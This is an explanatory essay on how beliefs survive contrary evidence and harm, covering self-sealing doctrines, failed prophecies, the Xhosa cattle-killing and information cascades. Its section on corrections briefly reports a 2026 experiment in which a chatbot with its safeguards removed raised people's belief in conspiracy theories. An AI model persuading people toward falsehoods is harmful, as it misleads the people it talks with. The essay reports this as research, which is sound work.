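Believers may also distrust people outside the faith. Will Gervais and colleagues described a man who tortured animals and later killed people, and asked participants whether he was more likely to be a teacher or a teacher who did not believe in God. The second answer can't be more likely, because every unbelieving teacher is a teacher, but people chose it much more often than they chose "a religious teacher" when that was the second option. *Intuitive moral bias favors the religiously faithful* replicated this and found that people also tend to assume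 an unusually helpful person believes in God. The distrust of unbelievers seems mostly unfair. Two studies of Americans in *The amoral atheist?* found no link between religiosity and amoral tendencies, although unbelievers cared less about loyalty, authority and purity.

Religion doesn't inevitably make believers hostile to outsiders. Pakistan used a lottery to decide who could make the pilgrimage to Mecca. In 2009, David Clingingsmith, Asim Khwaja and Michael Kremer compared winners with losers and found that the pilgrims were more accepting of other religions and of schooling for girls.

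### When all three accounts are right

The three accounts can each explain a different part of the same religion. In a hypothetical village, people sense that their dead relatives are still nearby because the idea is easy to believe. Someone adds that the dead punish theft, and the village prospers because people can leave their tools outside. A generation later, the elders add that the dead also punish widows who remarry. The original belief was a by-product of human psychology, the threat against thieves helped the group, and the threat against widows frightens them for the benefit of their in-laws.

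A better test would therefore compare teachings rather than whole religions. Researchers could follow several hundred new sects from their founding, including the many that fail, and record when each adopts a rule and how its births, conversions and departures change afterwards. They would also need to know how members fare compared with similar people who wanted to join but could not.

If a ban on drinking spreads because sober groups prosper and their members live longer, it is an adaptation that serves believers. A belief in ghosts that is equally common in growing and dying sects looks like a by-product. The best candidate for a parasite is a rule such as shunning people who leave, since it keeps in members who would rather go. But shunning can also protect a group that its members value. To show that it is a parasite, researchers would need evidence that it spreads even where it makes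 both the group and its members worse off, and nobody has yet assembled such data.

In a comment on the Seshat work, the historian Alan Strathern suggests that promises of salvation could help a religion replace its rivals, whether or not they did anything for the society that adopted it. Defeat discredits a god who promises only victory, but not one who also rewards the faithful after death. One could test this idea by comparing kingdoms that converted with neighbours that did not. If salvation religions kept spreading while the converted kingdoms fared no better, benefit to the group cannot explain their spread. We would still need to find out whether the new believers were worse off than before.

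## How do belief systems survive evidence against them?

Nobody alive can check a promise of reward after death, so events such as a lost war don't refute it. But many belief systems include claims that people can check, and some last for centuries even though those claims keep failing. A belief system is self-sealing if it gives believers reasons to discount evidence against it. Believers in a secret plot may expect to find no documents, because the plotters would have burned them. They may also be told from the start that critics take bribes or serve the enemy. Where a group punishes doubt, people who notice a failed claim tend to keep quiet.

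### The poison oracle

The anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard described a famous case in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937), based on his fieldwork in southern Sudan. A Zande man who suspected his wife of adultery could consult the poison oracle. A helper gave a chicken poison made from a forest creeper and told the poison to kill the bird if she was guilty. To confirm the answer, they repeated the test on a second chicken, this time telling the poison to spare the bird if she was guilty. The verdict stood only if one bird died and the other lived.

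If chickens died at random half the time, the two tests would contradict each other in half of all cases. The Azande knew contradictions happened and had several explanations for them. They could say that someone had gathered the wrong creeper or broken a taboo, that the poison was too old, or that a witch had interfered. They already believed in taboos and witches for other reasons, so they didn't have to invent anything to protect the oracle. A contradiction could even strengthen their belief in witches. Evans-Pritchard thought they reasoned very well within their beliefs but had no other set of ideas with which to question those beliefs.

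He ran his own household by the oracle for a time and found it as satisfactory as any other method he knew. If a family can't agree on where to build a house, a quick and final answer is useful even if it is random. The oracle was much more harmful when people used it to decide which neighbour had killed a relative by witchcraft.

### Excuses inside and outside the doctrine

The philosopher Karl Popper had a similar complaint about theories he met as a young man in Vienna. Suppose one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another gives his life trying to save a child. A follower of the psychologist Alfred Adler could say that both men felt inferior, and that one had to prove he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper argued that because no behaviour could count against the theory, behaviour that fits it doesn't support it either. He thought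 Marxism, by contrast, began with predictions that could fail, and that when they did, its followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree again.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman distinguish defences that are part of a doctrine from arguments that its defenders bring in from elsewhere. In psychoanalysis, a patient who rejects the analyst's interpretation may be showing "resistance", which the theory predicts. Boudry and Braeckman call this built-in protection an epistemic defence mechanism. An astrologer who fails a test and replies that science can't explain everything is using what they call an immunizing strategy. The reply isn't part of astrology, and a dowser could use it too. A built-in defence probably protects a doctrine more reliably, because converts learn it with the doctrine, whereas an improvised one depends on someone thinking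 of it.

### Sound reasoning from a bad start

The psychologist Samuel Gershman (2018) argues in *How to never be wrong* that people can hold on to a belief after a failed prediction without reasoning badly, because doing so can follow from the ordinary rules of probability. He uses examples from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers saved the theory by supposing that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and soon found Neptune. Urbain Le Verrier, who had helped to work out where Neptune should be, later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, Vulcan. Many astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it doesn't exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

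Suppose a woman is 95 percent sure that a prophet is genuine. He predicts that the sick in her village will recover by spring if everyone keeps a fast, and she thinks there is an even chance that someone will break it. Spring comes and the sick are no better. Out of 1,000 equally likely cases that fit her earlier beliefs, the prophet is genuine in 950, and everyone keeps the fast in 475 of those. The failure rules out only those 475 cases. That leaves 475 cases in which he is genuine but someone broke the fast, and 50 in which he is a fraud, so her trust falls only to about 90 percent.

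In every remaining case with a genuine prophet, someone broke the fast. So if she still trusts him, she has to be certain of an excuse that she had thought no better than a coin toss. The general formula is:

P(h | d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h))

Here h is the belief that the prophet is genuine, a is the assumption that the village kept the fast, and d is the failure. If P(h) is 0.95 and P(a | h) is 0.5, then P(h | d) is 0.905.

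The effect of further failures depends on the excuse. If each prediction needs a fresh excuse with an even chance of being true, each failure halves the odds that the prophet is genuine. But if the excuse is that the village is sinful and stays sinful, the woman expects the next prediction to fail even if the prophet is genuine, so another failure gives her no new evidence about the prophet.

| Failed predictions | Trust if each needs a new excuse | Trust if one excuse covers them all |
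|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 83% | 90% |
| 3 | 70% | 90% |
| 4 | 54% | 90% |
| 5 | 37% | 90% |

A believer who always has an excuse for a prophet's failures can keep her belief, but it becomes useless for prediction because she expects the same results from a genuine prophet as from a fraud.

This kind of reasoning can't justify treating a leaked memo as proof of a plot and the lack of a memo as proof of a good cover-up. If finding a memo would make someone more confident that there was a plot, then finding none should make her at least slightly less confident.

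Beliefs can survive contrary evidence when people distrust its source. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about the same two invented studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it didn't. Both sides became more convinced of their original views. Gershman cites later work showing that this could be rational if the readers suspected researchers of slanting their results, because an unwelcome study would then mainly be evidence of bias. Tobacco companies exploited this kind of suspicion for years by attacking the science on smoking as a whole, so they didn't have to answer each study.

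Gershman assumes that the excuse, if true, would fully explain the failure. He gives evidence that people, including small children, prefer explanations like this, but he leaves open whether they reason in the way he describes. The larger problem is the believer's starting confidence of 95 percent. An outsider who gave the prophet a 20 percent chance of being genuine would drop to 11 percent by the same reasoning. Most believers get their starting confidence from parents and neighbours, and sound reasoning won't quickly correct it if the doctrine comes with a good excuse.

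### The doctrines that are left

Like the threats in chain letters, these defences can become common without anyone designing them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new doctrines happen to include a good excuse for failure. Every ten years, each doctrine suffers an embarrassing failure, and half of those without an excuse lose their followers, compared with a tenth of those with one. After fifty years, about 28 doctrines without an excuse and 59 with one remain, so the share with an excuse has risen from 10 to 68 percent.

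Boudry and Braeckman suggest that many excuses are suspiciously convenient because of this sort of selection. Blancke, Boudry and Braeckman (2018) extend the approach in *Whence pseudoscience?* to the question of why some pseudoscientific beliefs become widespread and others don't. Selection seems a good explanation of why old doctrines so often have an answer for everything. But a doctrine can also last because it is true, or because it never contained any claims that people could check, so survival alone isn't a sign that a belief is self-sealing.

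The same arithmetic is a reason to be careful about generalising from the doctrines that survive. In the example, more than 900 of the 1,000 doctrines have disappeared, and someone who studied only the rest would conclude that believers can explain away almost anything.

### When Prophecy Fails

The best-known study of a failed prediction may have misled readers in this way. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that a flood would strike on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, pretending to believe. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that when no saucer came, Martin said she had received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had avoided reporters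 now contacted them to spread the news.

Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when a belief clashes with something else they know. Someone who has given up a job for a prophecy can't easily admit that the prophecy was false. Winning converts relieves the discomfort, because their agreement makes the belief seem more plausible.

In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), Thomas Kelly uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to dispute almost all of this. The group had been seeking converts for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's main followers, had sent the prophecy to editors, and a magazine had printed it. A few days before the predicted flood, the researchers wrote in their own notes that the recruiting seemed to be getting organised.

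The notes also show that Riecken had become "Brother Henry", whom members revered as a messenger from space. After the saucers failed to appear, he ridiculed Martin's first explanation and walked out. Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after he came back and declared that his doubts had gone. The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Later followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, which neither defend the prophecy nor promote the message.

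The book can no longer serve as evidence of what believers do when left alone. But Kelly's claim that "belief died" goes too far. Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted instead of their bodies, which is the kind of excuse Gershman describes. He and Martin also kept believing in messages from space. The historian Aaron Gulyas, interviewed in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, thinks Kelly should have given this more weight.

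Kelly answers that many of the members had believed in aliens before they met Martin, and that Festinger's theory was about her particular prophecy. This is a fair criticism of Festinger. But for understanding how belief systems survive, it matters that Martin stopped predicting a date and still believed in the aliens. Within two years she was telling an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm, even with messages from space, so the passing of a date could no longer prove her wrong.

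Other groups mostly haven't behaved as Festinger predicted. In studies that Kelly cites, a Pentecostal group showed no burst of recruiting after its predicted apocalypse failed to arrive, a Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm, and Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less successfully. Melton argued in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985) that religious groups usually survive a failed prophecy and often emerge stronger. Kelly rechecked the five groups Melton used as examples and found that two had fallen apart at once and one had lost many members, while nobody could verify what became of another. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2023), he argues that the survivors look typical only because they are easier to find. Some groups do survive, including the Jehovah's Witnesses.

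The theory of cognitive dissonance doesn't depend on Martin's group. *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (QOSHE, 2026), a defence by researchers in the field, points to thousands of later experiments. In one, Christians who accepted an article denying that Jesus was the son of God then believed in his divinity more strongly. But in a large replication in 2024, people who wrote an essay against their own opinion moved towards the essay's position whether or not they had been given a choice about writing it. The theory predicts a larger change in those given a choice, although its defenders say that even the people without one felt fairly free.

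### Can evidence get through?

When Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people, participants generally moved towards the facts. The study found no reliable "backfire effect", in which a correction strengthens the false belief it targets. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had reported such an effect in 2010, after conservatives who read a correction to the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe it. Nyhan has since written that backfire is rare, and that false beliefs last mainly because corrections wear off or never reach the people who need them.

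Conspiracy theories should be a harder test, since believers can dismiss anyone who disagrees as part of the plot. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 believers to describe a conspiracy theory they held and the evidence that persuaded them. Some then discussed it with the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which answered their particular points over three rounds, while others discussed an unrelated topic with it. Discussing the theory reduced belief in it by about 20 percent on average, enough to lower a confidence rating of 80 out of 100 to about 64. The effect was still present two months later, and it appeared even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. The conversations also weakened belief in conspiracy theories they hadn't covered. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a fact-checker rated 99.2 percent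 of the model's claims true.

This fits Gershman's advice to take apart the supporting assumptions before attacking the central belief. A general rebuttal of theories about the Kennedy assassination may never mention the photograph that convinced a particular reader, whereas the chatbot could address it directly. In follow-up work, Costello and his colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they told the model to persuade people without using facts. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that the method also works on beliefs with a much longer history and deep ties to religious and ethnic prejudice. Costello, Pennycook and Rand were also on that team, so replications by unconnected researchers would be more convincing.

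Even after belief fell by 20 percent, most participants still believed their theory. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton compares such theories to junk food that leaves people hungry, and thinks the needs that attracted people to them remain. People who are open to argument can also be led away from the truth. In experiments that Costello and others reported in 2026, a chatbot with its safeguards removed could raise undecided people's belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it could lower it.

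Still, these trials show that many beliefs thought to be immune to evidence weaken a little when someone patient who knows the details argues against them. They don't test what happens when doubt is dangerous, because the participants sat alone at a computer and nobody they knew had to find out that they had changed their minds. A Zande man who stopped trusting the poison oracle would still have had to face its verdict if a neighbour accused him.

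## What stops a belief that destroys its believers?

The Azande could keep trusting the poison oracle because its mistakes ruined one household at a time. A belief that ruined nearly everybody who held it should disappear much sooner. Jan Kulveit calls this a floor on harm, meaning that ideas cannot persist if they are too destructive to the people who hold them. His main example is the Xhosa of southern Africa, most of whom killed their cattle in 1856 and 1857 because of a prophecy, and then starved. Nobody believes the prophecy today, but that doesn't show that it disappeared because its believers died.

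### The prophecy

By 1856 the Xhosa had been resisting the Cape Colony for nearly eighty years. Peires (1986), in *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, describes how Britain annexed about half of their country in 1847, and how its troops burned crops and seized cattle in the war of 1850–53. The war left many families without a calf or a bag of seed corn. Sir George Grey, who became governor at the end of 1854, then set British magistrates over the chiefs. A ship carrying Friesian bulls had also brought lungsickness, a cattle disease with no cure. Chief Phatho lost 2,400 of his 2,500 cattle to it.

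In 1888, the Xhosa historian William Gqoba published an account of what followed, based on interviews with believers. Nongqawuse, who was about sixteen, and another girl were guarding the fields against birds when they met two men, who gave the names of people long dead. The men told her that the whole nation would rise from the dead if the living killed all their cattle, which they had reared with hands defiled by witchcraft. People also had to stop planting, dig new grain pits and build new houses. Nongqawuse's uncle Mhlakaza passed the message to the chiefs, and the Xhosa king, Sarhili, ordered his people to obey.

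The Xhosa were told that if they killed their cattle, the dead would rise. Peires (1987) argues in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* that this sounded less strange to them than it does now. They thought the dead stayed close to their families, and missionaries had told them about the resurrection. They blamed major diseases on witchcraft or their own misconduct, and sacrificed cattle to put things right. A man who expected lungsickness to kill his herd anyway had less to lose by killing it himself.

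Peires thinks the cattle-killing would not have happened without the cattle disease lungsickness. The disease never reached Chief Anta's herds in the mountains, and his was the only Xhosa chiefdom that took no part. For nearly a year, Chief Feni refused to kill his cattle. He began only in April 1857, when the disease broke out among them, even though the prophecy had already failed several times. But the disease can't be the whole explanation, because the Mfengu, African allies of the colony, reported losing at least 90 percent of their cattle to it, and almost all of them refused to kill the rest.

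Other historians put less weight on lungsickness. *Nongqawuse's Prophecies Revisited* (Slingers, 2022) reports that Christian Andreas found earlier writers had used inaccurate figures for how many cattle the disease killed, and that Jack Lewis explained the movement by class conflict. Slingers himself thinks that religious belief mattered most. Bradford and Qotole, in *Ingxoxo enkulu ngoNongqawuse (A Great Debate about Nongqawuse's Era)*, note that Gqoba and the men who debated his account mention the epidemic in only one sentence. They also object that historians have made Mhlakaza the main actor, although Gqoba regarded Nongqawuse as a seer in her own right. Peires identified Mhlakaza as an archdeacon's former servant, which would help to explain the Christian ideas in the prophecy, but *Raising the dead* (Davies, 2007) calls that identification a delusion. Some of these criticisms seem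 right, but if the disease had not mattered, the contrast between Anta and Feni would be a strange coincidence.

### Believers and refusers

The believers called themselves *amathamba*, the soft ones, meaning people who put their duty to others before their own interests. The refusers were *amagogotya*, which Peires translates as hard or stingy, though Bradford and Qotole think it meant people who would not obey a seer. The core of the refusers were rich councillors, some of whom had begun to sell meat and corn they would once have shared. The believers were mostly ordinary people who still relied on sharing to get through bad years. The norm of sharing had protected them from hunger, but it now made a neighbour who kept his cattle look like a traitor.

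Peires estimates that about 85 percent of men were believers. He based this on how many men were gone from seven chiefdoms by December 1857, so the figure counts every man who had died or left to look for food as a believer, whatever he thought of the prophecy. Some people certainly killed their cattle without believing the prophecy. Gqoba wrote that relatives threatened the unwilling with spears. Gxabagxaba, one of the king's councillors, said that he owed his wealth to the royal family and would give it up out of obedience. He went insane and died soon afterwards. When one young woman told her father that the things he was pointing to on a hillside were thorn bushes, he threatened to kill her if she said so again.

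Nongqawuse first expected the dead to rise in mid-August 1856. When they did not, Sarhili blamed people for selling their cattle instead of sacrificing them. Until then, believers had been free to sell, and those who did at least had some money. Now they sacrificed the animals and sold the hides for next to nothing, so the failed prophecy made the movement more destructive.

More dates passed in November, January and February. Believers blamed the refusers, saying the new cattle could not rise until the old ones were dead, and they attacked the refusers' herds and gardens. They could use this excuse as long as anyone still owned cattle. The movement ended after another disappointment in May 1857.

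### The famine and the governor

Peires accepts estimates that the Xhosa slaughtered 400,000 cattle and that 40,000 people starved to death. Daily Dispatch's *Disease and dispossession the catalyst behind great cattle killing* (2026) gives a figure of 300,000 to 400,000 cattle. At least 40,000 more people left home to look for food, and by the end of 1857 more than 29,000 had registered for work in the colony.

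Grey and his officials claimed that the chiefs had planned the cattle-killing to start a war. In *The Late Great Plot*, Peires (1985) rejects this claim, although many official documents seem to support it. Bradford and Qotole say the colonial authorities used the supposed plot as a pretext for taking most of the Xhosa's land. According to Hansard, the Colonial Secretary told the House of Commons that a delusion had caused the famine.

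Peires puts most of the blame on Grey, the governor. *Jeff Peires Reprises 'The Dead Will Arise' for History in Public Life* (Kros, 2022) recounts his argument that Grey belonged to a system that had made people desperate, and then used their hunger to speed up the conquest. Peires has also written about Grey's conflict with a committee of colonists who tried to feed the starving. A government that wanted to keep the Xhosa alive on their own land could have saved many of them, so the prophecy alone does not account for the death toll.

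### When does a deadly belief die out?

Kulveit's argument borrows from the study of disease. A pathogen that kills its hosts quickly gives them little time to infect anyone else. Biologists call this the virulence-transmission trade-off, and a simple version for beliefs looks like this:

new believers per believer = persuasion rate / (rate of leaving + ordinary death rate + deaths caused by the belief)

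Suppose each believer converts 0.5 outsiders a year, and believers leave or die of ordinary causes at a combined rate of 0.2 a year. The average believer stays for five years and makes 2.5 converts, so the belief spreads. If the belief also kills believers at a rate of 0.4 a year, the average believer lasts only 20 months and makes 0.83 converts. Each generation of believers is smaller than the last, and the belief dies out.

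| Belief | Persuasion rate | Leaving and ordinary deaths | Deaths it causes | New believers per believer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.50 |
| Deadly | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.83 |
| Somewhat less deadly | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.11 |
| Deadly, but its martyrs attract converts | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.67 |

The third belief in the table eventually kills 56 percent of the people who adopt it (0.25 out of a total removal rate of 0.45), and it still spreads while there are plenty of outsiders left to persuade. The fourth is as deadly as the second but does better than the harmless one, because its martyrs win so many converts. So selection doesn't always favour the milder version. In 1950, Australians released the myxoma virus to control rabbits. The original strain killed more than 99 percent of those it infected. Milder strains largely replaced it within a few years, but the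 most common of them still killed most infected rabbits.

So the floor can be very low even where the formula applies. The formula also covers only the deaths of believers. Outsiders can die in any number without changing the result, and so can young children, who persuade nobody. Pain and poverty matter only if they drive believers away or make them less persuasive. A believer's death does not slow the belief if she has already persuaded everyone she was going to persuade.

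### Deaths or disappointment?

Most of the prophecy's victims died after its message had reached every Xhosa chiefdom, so their deaths could hardly have stopped it from spreading. Slingers dates the 40,000 deaths from starvation to the months after February 1857.

The deaths probably didn't end the belief either. Peires writes that some 80 percent of the Xhosa were dead or homeless by the end. If this means 40,000 dead and 40,000 displaced, there had been about 100,000 Xhosa. About 85,000 of them were believers, if the estimate for men holds for everyone. Even if everyone who died was a believer, some 45,000 believers survived. These figures are very rough, but they suggest that at least half of the believers survived and gave the prophecy up. The Xhosa people survived too, and today more than eight million South Africans speak Xhosa as their first language.

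The formula gives the same result whether believers die or change their minds, since either way they stop recruiting. But the difference matters a great deal for the floor. Deaths can remove a harmful belief without anyone understanding what went wrong, while disappointment removes it only if people see the harm, connect it with the belief and are free to stop. Kulveit could reply that deaths and disappointment went together, because people with empty grain pits could no longer pretend that all was well. That is fair, but it holds only because the prophecy asked for nearly everything and set a date. A prophet who asked for one cow in ten, and promised a reward at no particular time, might have kept his followers for generations.

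Even hunger and failure did not turn everyone against the belief. Futshane, an old councillor, held out for more than a year, then suddenly began killing his cattle at the end, while his son fled with his own herd.

Earlier failures had not discredited this kind of prophecy. In 1818 and 1819, a prophet named Nxele told the Xhosa to kill their red cattle and destroy their stored corn, and tried to raise the dead from a cavern under a rock. He later drowned while escaping from Robben Island, but people kept expecting him to return. Mlanjeni ordered the sacrifice of yellow and dun cattle before the war of 1850. In 1855, at least five prophets were telling people to kill their cattle. Nongqawuse's spirits said they were the people Nxele and Mlanjeni had spoken of.

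The hope outlived the disaster of 1857 as well. According to Bradford and Qotole, a Xhosa historian wrote during a drought and famine in the 1880s that Sifuba-sibanzi, the "Broad-Chested One" of Nongqawuse's prophecy, was coming to deliver people from the government. In the 1920s, Wellington Buthelezi told people in the Transkei that black Americans would arrive in aeroplanes to free them, and many of his followers killed their pigs, which a family could lose and still eat. Perhaps people remembered what the earlier prophecy had done to them and would no longer risk everything, though two later cases can't establish this. One prophecy and its demand disappeared in 1857, but most of the ideas behind it remained available to the next prophet.

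### Turning the harm on other people

Other destructive movements differ mainly in whom they killed.

| Movement | Deaths | Who died | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiping war, China, 1850–64 | 20 million or more | soldiers on both sides, and civilians through massacre, hunger and disease | imperial armies destroyed it |
| Jonestown, Guyana, 1978 | 918 | almost all members, about 300 of them children | the church dissolved |
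| Aum Shinrikyo, Japan, 1994–95 | more than 20 in two sarin attacks | mostly outsiders | smaller successor groups survive |
| Shakahola, Kenya, 2023 | more than 400 | members and their children | police arrested the leader |

Jonestown is the best evidence for a limit on how much a belief can harm its believers and still survive. Jim Jones's church, the Peoples Temple, had lasted for more than twenty years when he had his followers poison their children and then themselves, with armed guards standing by. But the church also collapsed in California, where hundreds of its members were still alive, so disgrace must have been part of the cause.

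Prosecutors say the preacher Paul Mackenzie told his followers at Shakahola, in Kenya, to starve themselves in order to meet Jesus. His arrest and the discovery of hundreds of bodies should have been enough warning against such teaching, but in 2025 investigators dug up more than 30 further bodies in the same part of the country and linked them to similar teaching.

A belief that leads its followers to kill other people can last longer, because conquest brings in food, land and recruits. Hong Xiuquan, the leader of the Taiping, believed he was the younger brother of Jesus. His movement held Nanjing for eleven years, and the war killed about 500 times as many people as the Xhosa famine. But the people it attacked fought back and eventually won. Aum Shinrikyo's attacks likewise led the police to crack down on the group, and Japan later executed the group's founder and twelve of his followers.

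A belief is much more likely to last if its victims can't fight back effectively. The doctrines that Europeans used to justify the Atlantic slave trade lasted for centuries. Slave ships carried about 12.5 million Africans, and nearly two million of them died on the way. Few people who taught these doctrines suffered for it, and many grew rich.

Movements can also last by asking less of their members or predicting less. Aleph, Aum's main successor, apologised for the attacks and says it has given up the teachings that permitted killing, although the authorities still watch it. The Seventh-day Adventists grew out of a movement that expected Christ on 22 October 1844. They decided that the date marked an event in heaven, set no new one, and now have more than 20 million members. A vaguer prediction is harder to disprove, as in Dorothy Martin's case, and gives believers less reason to leave their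 crops unharvested.

These cases are all famous for how many people died or how many believers remain, so we can't use them to estimate how often a dangerous prophecy fades before anyone acts on it. They do suggest a limit on how much a belief could harm its believers and still last. No people has kept up a custom of destroying its whole food supply every year, and it is hard to see how one could. But a belief could lead a people to do this once, killing perhaps two-fifths of them before the survivors dropped it, and a similar belief could appear a generation later. Footbinding could cripple girls for a thousand years because they lived to bind their own daughters' feet. The limit gave almost no protection to victims who were slaves or enemies, since the belief could survive without them.

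## Can people who copy each other sensibly all end up worse off?

A custom that starves its followers soon loses them, but many harmful practices do far less damage and can last without a prophet or a well-defended doctrine. Economists have described two ways sensible people can keep such a practice going. In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices as evidence of what works, so nobody adds new evidence. In a harmful convention, people may fully understand a practice's effects, but anyone who gives it up alone ends up worse off.

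### Three doctors and an operation

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that cascades can start from very little evidence. Suppose the doctors in a town decide, one after another, whether to adopt a new operation that is as likely to harm patients as to help them. Each has a private clue, such as how one patient fared, that is right 60 percent of the time. The doctors see what their colleagues chose but not the clues behind the choices.

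Dr Adams goes first and follows her clue. If she adopts the operation, Dr Baker can tell that her clue was favourable. He adopts it too if his own clue is favourable. If it isn't, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose both have adopted it and Dr Clark has an unfavourable clue. She knows that Adams's clue was favourable and that Baker's probably was. Their choices make it 63 percent likely that the operation helps, and her own clue lowers this only to 53 percent, so she should adopt it anyway. Everyone after her can see that she would have adopted it whatever her clue was, so they learn nothing from her choice. They face the same decision she did and adopt it too.

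If Adams and Baker choose differently, Clark starts afresh. But doctors rarely go on disagreeing for long. A cascade has begun after two doctors in 76 percent of cases, and after ten in more than 99.9 percent. The chance that it settles on the better option is:

p(1 + p) / (2(1 − p + p²))

Here p is the accuracy of a clue. If p is 0.6, the result is 0.63, so about 37 percent of cascades settle on the worse option. A doctor who ignored her colleagues would be wrong 40 percent of the time, so copying improves the town's accuracy by only about three percentage points. If the doctors had shared their clues instead, the majority of the first hundred clues would have pointed to the better option about 98 percent of the time. Even when clues are right 80 percent of the time, one cascade in seven settles on the worse option.

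The order of the clues can determine the outcome. If two favourable clues come before two unfavourable ones, the whole town adopts the operation, but nobody does if the two unfavourable clues come first.

No doctor in this example reasons badly, and the operation can spread without the kind of feature that makes people pass on a chain letter. But when a doctor follows her colleagues, her choice doesn't reveal her own clue to the doctors who come later. Copying the majority of ten hunters works well if each has judged independently, but these doctors have been watching one another.

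A slightly better-informed leader can even make things worse. If everyone knows that Adams's clues are right 61 percent of the time, Baker should follow her even against his own clue, and the whole town then relies on a single clue. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of thirty years of research, mentions an old remedy. In the Sanhedrin, the high court of the ancient Hebrews, judges voted from most junior to most senior, so that junior judges had to commit themselves before hearing their seniors' votes.

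### Why cascades are fragile

The thousandth doctor in a cascade knows that nearly all the choices before hers carry no information. If someone then publishes an unfavourable report that is no more reliable than one doctor's clue, the chance that the operation helps falls from 63 to 53 percent. A doctor whose own clue is also unfavourable should put the chance at 43 percent and refuse to operate. Doctors therefore start using their own clues again, however many colleagues have adopted the operation.

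A few public reports can make the right cascade much more likely. In an example from the 1992 paper, clues are right 75 percent of the time, and without public reports the thousandth person is in the right cascade 81 percent of the time. This rises to 86 percent with an average of one report along the way, and to 98 percent with an average of ten.

A weak report can start a cascade if it comes before anyone has decided. Early studies suggested that oat bran lowers cholesterol, and oat bran products suddenly became popular. A new study contradicted this and ended the fad, but a later one suggested that oat bran was moderately effective after all.

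People may also abandon a practice merely because they suspect that circumstances have changed. In another example from the 1992 paper, there is a 5 percent chance that the better option has changed, but a more than 9 percent chance that people switch. Fashions often change without any deep cause.

### Tonsils

For decades, surgeons removed the tonsils of millions of children more or less routinely. An English committee called the operation "a routine prophylactic ritual". Doctors had taken it up without support from any controlled study. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a physician's judgment that most of these operations were unnecessary and that some children died from them. In 1938, surgeons in some regions of England operated half as often as the national average, and in others three times as often, and only differences in medical opinion seemed to explain this.

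A survey by the American Child Health Association in the 1930s suggests that doctors could tell little from looking at a child's throat about whether the tonsils should come out. Of 1,000 New York schoolchildren, 611 had already had theirs removed. Doctors examined the other 389 and recommended the operation for 174. Different doctors then examined the remaining 215 and recommended it for 99. If the first examination had reliably identified diseased tonsils, the second should have found few. With such weak evidence from their own examinations, doctors had good reason to follow their colleagues.

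A pure cascade should have collapsed once critics published their doubts, but around 1970 surgeons in New England were still removing tonsils six times as often as surgeons in Sweden. Other motives probably helped keep the operation common. Surgeons earned fees for it, and parents could blame a doctor who did nothing if their child fell ill again.

An operation for angina, or chest pain from heart disease, is a clearer example of fragility. In the 1950s surgeons treated angina by tying off an artery in the chest. In 1959, Leonard Cobb and colleagues reported a trial with only 17 patients. Some got the full operation and others only the cut in the skin, without knowing which they had received. Both groups improved by about the same amount, and surgeons soon abandoned the operation.

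### Cascades in the laboratory

In 1997, the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory with students. One urn held two light balls and a dark one, and another held two dark balls and a light one. The experimenters secretly chose an urn, and six students in turn drew a ball in private, put it back and announced which urn they thought it came from. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the draws made one possible. Hung and Plott repeated the experiment in *Information Cascades* (2001) and also saw substantial cascades.

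But the students did not copy as faithfully as the theory requires. More than a quarter of the time, those whose own ball contradicted a cascade went against it. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, tested what such defections lead to in longer sequences of 20 or 40 people. Cascades formed in all 322 sequences, but only 25 had one that lasted unbroken to the end. In 84 percent of the breaks, the person who broke the cascade had a clue that contradicted it, so later people could learn from the break. Cascades collapsed and formed again, and when one reversed, it switched from the wrong answer to the right one more often than the other way round.

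Georg Weizsäcker pooled 13 such experiments in 2010 and found that people follow others less than is good for them. On average, they went against their own clue only when the odds were more than two to one that it was wrong. This stubbornness lost them money, but it helps those who come later, who see more of the evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues' review makes a similar point about overconfident people.

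Permanent cascades are therefore probably rarer than the original model implies. According to the review, complete cascades also usually require a choice between a few options, such as whether to operate. If people can adjust what they do by small amounts, as a cook can with salt, each choice reveals a little of what they know, so learning may be slow but doesn't stop. Even a temporary cascade can be serious. One study in the review found that patients turned down good kidneys for transplant because patients ahead in the queue had refused them.

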